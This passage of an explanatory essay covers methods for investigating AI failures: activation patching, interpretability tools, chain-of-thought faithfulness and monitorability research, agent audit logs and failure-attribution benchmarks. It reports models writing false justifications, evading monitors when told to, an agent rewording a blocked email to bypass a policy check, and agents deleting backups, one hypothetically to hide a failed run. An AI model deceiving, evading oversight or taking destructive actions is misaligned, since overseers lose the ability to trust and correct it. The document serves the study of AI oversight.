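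When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on this set of tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, so the wording did affect its performance. A test that showed only that words matter would therefore not have revealed the problem either.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can alter the activations and watch what the robot does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot model's activations during task A. They then gave the robot task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations at each time step t with the recorded ones:

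H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

If the overwritten numbers control the movement, the robot should start doing task A. Overwriting two late layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements produced movements that resembled task A more than task B 99.6 per cent of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes.

The researchers repeated the test with a real robot arm that could either stack blocks or put a plush toy in a bowl. The arm switched to the injected task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Any large disturbance might make a network misbehave, so they also injected random changes of the same size. These produced the other task in only one of 48 runs, which is good evidence that the specific content of the activations mattered.

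The experiment also showed that "toy" would have been the wrong label for that content. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with the injected activations went to the old position in all 50 runs, and closed even if nothing was there. Without the injection, the arm found the object in its new place. The network evidently uses the camera to locate the object, but by the layers in question it tracks a position rather than the object.

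An engineer could try something similar on the hotel robot that may have stopped for a person or for a reflection on the floor. A probe for "person" defines a direction in the activations, which the engineer could remove before the network finishes its calculation. If the robot then drives on, and a random change of equal size leaves it stopped, the stop depended on whatever the probe detects. But if people and reflections always appeared together in the probe's training images, the probe may be detecting reflections. The engineer would need images that show one without the other.

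Results from one model also don't reliably predict results from another. By the same measure, the injected task dominated only 52.1 per cent of the time with SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent with GR00T N1.5, so the test has to use the model that was in the accident.

### Features and single neurons

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few items in a large list. Researchers call these items "features" and hope each corresponds to one concept. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on robot models and found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

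Removing single features had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept-task combinations, depending on the model. The researchers think the networks spread each concept over several features. An auditor who removed one feature at a time could therefore miss the cause, as with the hotel robot that stops for either cue.

A list of features can also leave out information the model needs. Grant and colleagues ran the robot model π0.5 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder that averaged over the 50 steps of each planned movement. The reconstructed activations captured more than 95 per cent of the variation by the standard measure, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

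Perhaps investigators could read the neurons directly, without the second network. Most researchers had thought this hopeless because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of its neurons.

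For the larger and newer Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7 per cent, because the models are different and "one main job" allows for small related offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition is too loose.

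*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports looking at neurons. It found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and used them to trace which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. This tracing matters more to an investigator than labelling what each neuron detects. If the hotel robot had a neuron for bright reflections, a high value would show that the network had detected one, but the brakes might still have depended on a different neuron.

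### Activations translated into English

The newest tools describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The versions in the paper account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, on a scale where guessing the average every time would score 0.

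One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues resembles a small incident investigation. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. References to deception appeared only at the point where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked this account with a separate method that estimates which features influenced an output, and again found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

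The check was necessary because the texts contain false statements at a rate the researchers call substantial, and longer training did not reduce the rate. A text might name a particular Korean king when the passage mentions only the dynasty. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more often true. These findings come from claims about the model's input, which anyone can check against the original passage, unlike claims about its reasoning.

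Researchers can run a causal test by editing a text, rebuilding the activation from it and feeding the change back into the model. When they changed the rabbit theme in one text to a mouse theme, the model used "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme instead of "rabbit", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A text can be good enough to pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly, just as a case number identifies a file without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites some evidence for this from an experiment by Chalnev, in which the texts picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.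 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the texts do not seem to work as a secret code, but their claims could still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a text separately, but checks only whether the activation supports it, not whether the model went on to use that information.

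Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on a question much like one an investigator would ask. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they determined whether the square had misled it by asking again without the square. They then had another model judge the same thing from the text alone.

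Performance on this test improved early in training and then levelled off. Giving the autoencoder activations from more layers did not help. A last round of training that rewarded true claims made the texts noticeably more accurate about the input but did not improve performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

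These texts are most useful when an investigator has no theory yet. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that auditing agents equipped with them found out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15 per cent of games. That was four to five times the rate of the baselines, though most investigations still failed.

### What a re-run requires

Bazzani and Mossing needed no interpretation to find out whether the square had misled the model, because they could ask the question again without it. An investigator can do the same with a robot's network if the operator has kept everything that went into the decision:

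| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, in the form the network received them | A cropped or recompressed image is a different input |
| Weights, the network's fitted parameters | After an update, the investigator is testing another network |
| Software version and type of processor | The same formula may run as a different sequence of operations |
| Random seeds, or the random numbers themselves | The network may produce a different movement from the same image |
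| Memory carried between steps | The network starts without the earlier images or unfinished plan it had at the time |

Recovering a network's internal state requires more than replaying logged belief updates, which can be done without the network. It also requires the random numbers the network used, which are easy to overlook. π0.5 starts each movement from random noise and refines it step by step, so Grant and colleagues reused the original noise when they replayed activations on the real arm. If the noise is lost, an investigator can still run the network 100 times on the same input with fresh noise. If the robot brakes in 97 of those runs, its failure to brake in the accident was a rare outcome for that input, but the re-runs would not reproduce the particular calculation that failed.

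### The same input, a different answer

Even with all of this, two runs may differ, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. For example, on an ordinary computer, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) traced most of the variation in language models' output to batching, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, which can change the last decimal place of a result. Willison quotes the paper's central finding, that the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, keeps changing. The answer to one person's question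 can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Such a small difference usually has no effect on the text, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. With "batch-invariant" software, which does its arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Morph, which sells code-editing models, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent.

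The slowdown can be greater in a busy service. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, adopted He's approach, but that a single request for a reproducible answer could slow the whole batch and cut throughput by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of this loss by padding batches to controlled sizes, so that the faster standard software always does its calculations in the same way. On three large models, its throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of batch-invariant software, with the same guarantee of reproducibility. Operators can now choose to make runs reproducible if they accept some loss of throughput.

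A network's output can vary with the other inputs processed in the same batch, as may happen on a shared server. A robot that runs its own network on board doesn't share a server with other users, but investigators could introduce the problem by re-running hundreds of recorded steps in one batch to save time. Before changing anything, they should repeat the original step and check that the result matches the logged command.

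### When the world would have answered differently

Once a rerun with the unchanged image matches the original run, an investigator can erase the reflection from the hotel robot's image and run the step again. The result is strong evidence of whether the reflection affected that single decision, because the network, the noise and the rest of the input are the same.

It is much harder to say what would have happened next. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and makes ten decisions a second. If the edited image makes it keep driving where it originally stopped, after five decisions it is half a metre past the place where the next recorded image was taken, and no camera recorded the view from there. Jeong and colleagues explain that a robot's internal state influences its action, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next internal state.

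Evidence from a single step can mislead an investigator. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the camera image the same, the models' intermediate predictions of the action shifted. In complete runs, however, the robots still mostly went for the usual object. After an accident, an investigator who saw only such a shift might tell a court that a clearer instruction would have prevented it.

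Investigators need a simulator to follow the consequences, and the answer depends on how the simulated people behave. The guest behind the hotel robot, for example, might have stepped aside or walked faster. Volvo dealt with this after the Tempe crash by simulating 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, which gives a range of outcomes.

### What should the recorder save?

Storing activations is expensive. OpenVLA has 32 layers after its input stage, each with 4,096 values for every token, a token being a piece of text or a patch of an image. At two bytes per value, one token takes

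32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

or about 262 KB. A step with 300 tokens takes 78.6 MB.

| Stored for one step | Size |
|---|---|
| Symbolic record in Temel's format | 2 to 5 KB |
| Two layers at one token | 16 KB |
| One camera image of 307,200 bytes | 307 KB |
| All 32 layers at all 300 tokens | 78.6 MB |

The full activations are 16,000 to 39,000 times as large as the symbolic record. At ten steps a second, they would take up 2.8 terabytes an hour.

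There is little reason to store the activations, because anyone who has the image, the other inputs and the weights can compute them again. The activations of one step take up as much space as 256 camera images. OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the operator needs only one copy per software version. Recomputing the activations also lets investigators apply probes invented after the accident. If exact re-runs are impossible, saving the activations of two layers at one token is a compromise that needs little storage. DIARC's probes also read only two layers.

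With that material, the choice of method depends on what the investigator needs to establish about the hotel robot:

| Question | Method | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Did the network have information about the person? | Probe | The information was present, though perhaps unused |
| Did that information make the robot stop? | Re-run with the image or the activations changed | The stop did or did not depend on it, in this network and on this input |
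| What else could have caused the stop? | Features, neurons or descriptions in words | A theory to test with a re-run |
| Would the guest have been safe if the robot had driven on? | Simulation of the whole scene | An estimate based on assumptions about the guest |

Re-running the model is the better way to investigate disputes about cause, and no method for reading activations replaces it. Both approaches require the model's weights, which a company that provides its model only over the internet normally keeps private. Outside investigators must then rely on the company to run the tests, or work from whatever text the model produced.

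## Does a language-model agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

A language-model agent's transcript records the messages it received, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought if the operator keeps it. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The disk is full. backup_old looks unused, so I'll delete it to make room," and then immediately deletes the folder, which holds a customer's backups. The written reasoning looks like an entry in a semantic execution trace because anyone can read it, it has a place in the order of events, and the model wrote it before acting.

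Programmers built the simulated cleaning robot so that its software had to check the logged beliefs before choosing a plan. A language model, by contrast, writes its reasoning one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. The sentence about the unused folder is therefore only one input to the delete command. The model can also respond directly to the customer's instructions and the list of files, so the deletion need not follow from that sentence. Some driving models likewise need not steer by the reasons they write.

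Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. Internal mechanisms are hard to read, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the arguments must have favoured "yes". The paper found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without any attempt to mislead the models. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

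### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers plant an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) does this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint's influence.

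The score is

faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches)

If a hint changes a model's answer on 50 of 200 questions and the model acknowledges the hint in 20 of those, it scores 40 per cent. The other 150 don't count because the hint did not change the answer. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions, since a model choosing among four options could pick the hinted one by luck.

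In an early measurement that Anthropic published in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. A false justification can harm an investigation more than a missing one. If the coding agent deleted the backup because a downloaded file contained an instruction to do so, but wrote "backup_old looks unused", the investigator would examine the agent's rules for freeing disk space and leave the file in place.

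How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. An investigator therefore can't apply a model's rate from one study to whatever may have influenced the agent in an incident.

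Some researchers think the test is too strict. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava found hints could shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The steps in such an explanation may have led to the answer even though the text leaves out what prompted them. That may be enough for judging whether a model reasons its way to answers, but after an incident, the investigator often most needs to know what prompted the steps.

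*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) suggests that models may leave hints out partly because of how they are trained. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75 per cent of the time, so copying them could give about 75 per cent accuracy. As training went on, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method each made the model mention hints substantially more often.

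### Editing the reasoning

The other main test changes the chain of thought and leaves the question alone. *Lie to Me* lists three kinds of edit from earlier work on Claude models. The reasons for them are as follows:

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The model may not have needed the missing steps | The missing steps mattered |
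| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the step or corrected it | The answer depended on that step |
| Paraphrase the text | The exact wording was probably unimportant | Something besides the meaning had an effect |

An investigator could apply this to the deleted backup by restoring the transcript to the moment before the command and replacing "looks unused" with "holds the only copy". If the agent still deletes the folder in repeated runs, the written reason that it looked unused probably didn't cause the deletion.

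*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that, in 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, models could still reach the correct answer after parts of their written reasoning were cut or mistakes were inserted. An unchanged answer is ambiguous because a careful reasoner would also notice and correct an inserted mistake. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This objection matters less for an audit, since re-running the agent with a sentence of its reasoning changed can still show whether that sentence affected the agent's command.

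### Tasks that need written steps

The best argument for relying on chain of thought is that models sometimes need it to reach an answer. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how much it can compute per token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish reasoning that only justifies an answer the model has already reached from reasoning that does part of the computation. In the second case, the text must contain at least some of what produced the answer.

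The experiment used two kinds of hint. A simple hint gives the wrong answer directly, in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gives a rule for calculating that answer, such as taking the remainder when 17 × 23 + 5 is divided by 4. The total is 396 and the remainder is 0, which might stand for option A. A model that can't do this calculation without writing out the steps must include them in its text to follow the hint, so anyone reading the text will see them.

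Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, GPT-5.5's difference dropped to 5 points, and most models were close to zero. The highest was 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always acknowledged them.

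Dhoot and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show why models ignored the complex hints. The models may have been unable to decode them, or they may have been less inclined to use a hint once they had to reason about it openly. Only the first explanation supports the argument that hidden influence is impossible on hard tasks.

Which tasks count as hard also differs between models. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model decoded the hints with and without written steps. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Evidence that one model needs to write out its steps is therefore only weak evidence that another does.

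Yet models often wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. They followed complex hints without mentioning them at most 30 per cent of the time, whatever the model or type of hint. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out the decoding a habit, and warn that other training could remove it.

An agent's motive can be simple even when its task is hard. An agent may need pages of text to find a way around a file permission, but a motive such as "so that nobody sees the failed run" takes no calculation. The necessity argument therefore gives an investigator much stronger grounds to expect the transcript to show how the agent worked out the task than why it did the task.

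### Are models writing down less?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute endorsed reading models' chains of thought, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. They were concerned with monitorability, which OpenAI's researchers define as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A model can be hard to monitor even when what it writes is faithful, if it leaves important things out.

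The evidence since then mostly points to a decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that does this well can leave steps out. The other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like, which can let it shape what a reader sees.

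Wang and colleagues found that reasoning without text improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 means the model is as unsure as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in the first and largest stage of training because doing so makes models better at almost everything, so this loss of monitorability comes with ordinary progress. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

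Changes in design can have a similar effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This weakens the necessity argument, because a model that can work out more between tokens has to write down less.

Models have very quickly become better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which models were told, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. By September, GPT-6 Astra was following such instructions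 in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These three figures are comparable because they are for reasoning of similar length, and longer reasoning is harder to control.

The causes are less clear. The March study found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, reduced controllability more than tenfold. But Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on what the training rewards.

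A model that can shape its written reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to hide something. In some separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to an account of the OpenAI study in Инк, a Russian business publication. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives more direct evidence. It reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

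Developers could reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. A model penalised for writing about cheating may stop writing about it and go on cheating. Their method avoids this known risk because it does not use a monitor's verdict as a reward. However, as with the driving model rewarded for consistency, reasoning that predicts the output need not have caused it. Another option is to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. It can sometimes match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

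### What can an auditor conclude?

Suppose an investigator considers it equally likely that the coding agent deleted the backup to hide a failed run and that it made an honest mistake. Suppose also that one honest mistake in 100 would come with a sentence such as "I'll delete this so nobody sees the failed run." The value of finding that sentence, or of not finding it, then depends on how often an agent with that intention would write it down. The rates below are made up, apart from the 25 per cent, which borrows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the hint test:

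| How often an agent hiding a failure writes so | Chance it was hiding a failure, if the sentence is there | Chance if the sentence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 25% | 96% | 43% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% |

In every row, a stated intention is good evidence that the agent had that intention. The absence of a stated intention is useful evidence against it only in the first row, where the agent could hardly have acted without writing its intention down. In the other two rows, it leaves the investigator's estimate close to the initial 50 per cent. As models write down less of their reasoning, real cases become more like those in the lower rows.

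The sentence still has to match what the agent did next, because models write down ideas they later reject. Even a real intention may not have produced the command. If the operator has kept what is needed to re-run the agent, the investigator can remove the sentence and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

An innocent explanation in an agent's written reasoning deserves less weight than an incriminating one. An agent that made an honest mistake would probably write "backup_old looks unused", but so might one trained to produce respectable reasons, so the statement is weak evidence of an honest mistake. Such explanations can also mislead the reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked transcripts of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also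 saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of transcripts, and in other tests the reasoning helped monitors catch problems. Still, an investigator would be wise to work out what the agent did from its actions before reading its reasons.

### Summaries and gaps

All of this assumes that the investigator has the original chain of thought, which many customers never receive. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, based on company documentation checked in May, that OpenAI gave users a summary of the reasoning and a count of its tokens. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary on some settings, but by default its Fable and Mythos models returned neither.

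Another model writes the summary, so the investigator has to trust the summary as well as the reasoning. The summary may omit the most important sentence, or fail altogether. In July 2026, a Claude Mythos agent planned an attack on a real software project, and the model meant to summarise its reasoning apparently refused to summarise the passage an investigator would most want to read. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, it wrote "I can't help with this line of thinking" where the summary should have been.

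The editing test also does not work on a summary, because the agent computed its command from the original reasoning, not the summary. If the operator has deleted the original, only the actions and their results remain as a direct record of the run. AI companies may hold the full text when their customers do not. OpenAI, for instance, monitors complete chains of thought from its own internal use of Astra, and outside investigators of one 2026 incident worked from raw reasoning.

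## How well can the cause of a failure be found in agent transcripts?

The customer whose backups the coding agent deleted will want to know which step went wrong and who was responsible. The agent's transcript may not answer either question, even if it is accurate. It may lack the necessary entries, and people and models often disagree about where a run failed even when the record is complete.

### What ordinary transcripts leave out

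A software agent's transcript contains messages, tool calls and results, and usually timings. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected fuller transcripts for research. For every step, they stored which agent acted, its full input, its output, and the arguments, result and status of each tool call. They also kept the agents' prompts and the system's code.

Everyday logs contain less information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and then emails someone information it should not have disclosed. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent reworded it and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

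They define five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The last column applies them to the deleted backup:

| Property | Auditor's question | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full delete command and its output, not just "shell tool used" |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs |
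| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | A field showing whether anyone approved the deletion |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer's request through each agent to the shell tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Signed entries or a hash chain |

Checking a log against a rule, such as one that requires an agent to get approval before it deletes a folder, can return "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". The third property depends on a proof by Nian and colleagues that the answer is always "undecidable" if a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains. Before deployment, engineers can list the rules they may one day have to check and confirm that the log has a field for each condition.

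The approval field and the responsibility chain link an action to the permission behind it. The chain might run from a user to an agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service. If one agent delegates to another and the log names only the second, the chain is broken. Signed delegation tokens that specify what an agent may do and for whom would help, but they cover only the moment of authorisation.

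Linking an action to its data is harder. Checking a rule such as "send nothing outside the company after reading customer data, unless someone has cleaned the data" requires a log that records what kind of data each step read. Aryan and Ekaputra's searchable graph also links an agent's actions to the files they used. But such links only show which data was available to the model, not which data influenced it. For example, a provenance record could list the customer's instructions, a list of files and a web page as inputs to the delete command, even if only one of them influenced it.

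Collecting this information need not slow an agent down much. Aegis is software that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs and signs a record of the decision. In tests cited by Nian and colleagues, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the immediate caller but only part of the chain above it. All of Nian and colleagues' evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

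### Naming the agent and the step

With a transcript in hand, the next task is failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test called Who&When. They call an error by agent *i* at step *t* decisive if

the run failed, and it would have succeeded had *i* acted correctly at *t*.

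If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours and was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, which the three then discussed until they agreed. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. On the one hand-designed system, which had longer logs, the best accuracy for the step was below 9 per cent.

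Larger tests followed in 2026. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built a benchmark called Traverse from long coding, computer-use and science runs. The percentages below come from different runs and different definitions, so they do not form a ranking:

| Test | What the method had to find | How far people agreed | Best result |
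|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Zhang and colleagues) | Agent and earliest decisive step | Unsure of 15 to 30% of labels | 53.5% agent, 14.2% step |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Component and step at which failure became inevitable | Alpha 0.72 for the component, 0.64 for the step | 66.7% component, 33.3% step |
| Traverse (Rahman and colleagues) | First mistake | Kappa 0.73 for the step | 26.8% in coding, 32.3% in computer use |

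Alpha and kappa measure agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Traverse results cover six general-purpose models. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels, and it found the first mistake more often than any of the six.

High agreement between annotators can also come from dropping the hard cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 on one set of runs, but its benchmark includes only runs where at least two of three annotators had already chosen the same step.

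Chen and colleagues measured the effect of leaving agents' inputs out of the trace. Their best method for analysing a finished trace identified the right step in 30 per cent of cases with the full trace and 17 per cent with only the agents' outputs. Accuracy for the responsible component fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the method re-run the system to test possible causes raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. In these tests, the method was given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the best step accuracy was 27.6 per cent.

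### One transcript, two right answers

Finding the cause is difficult partly because the benchmarks define it differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Under the Who&When definition, the cause is step 3, because a correct action there would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's definition, the cause is step 5, because the run was recoverable until the checker approved the invented fact. Both answers are consistent with the transcript, and which one an engineer needs depends on whether the goal is to reduce invented facts or improve the checker.

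Traverse takes a third approach, in which annotators mark the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, even if the agent later recovered. Agents recovered after their first mistake in 30.5 per cent of runs. This approach can reveal harm that a test of success misses. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Under the Who&When definition, that run has no decisive error because it did not fail.

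Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated airline and retail agents whose failures mostly came from giving up rather than doing something harmful. For only 66 of 596 failures, replaying the run confirmed a step that made success impossible. By convention, the other failures are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run.

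In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always picks the last step as the cause, without using the transcript, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule from a method's accuracy. If the last step is the answer in 80 per cent of the runs, a method with 80 per cent accuracy is no more accurate than the rule. Several published methods still have a clear advantage on other benchmarks after this correction.

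### Restarting the agent to check the label

Labels record what somebody thought after reading a transcript. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared them with a measurement. They restored a coding agent to a given step of a failed run, let it continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is

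Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the "decisive" step is the one with the largest loss. In this made-up run, the agent normally solves the task 60 per cent of the time:

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the task | 60% | |
| 1 | Reads the relevant files | 60% | 0 points |
| 2 | Blames the wrong function for the bug | 15% | 45 points |
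| 3 | Rewrites that function | 10% | 5 points |
| 4 | Runs a test, which fails | 10% | 0 points |
| 5 | Submits its work | 0% | 10 points |

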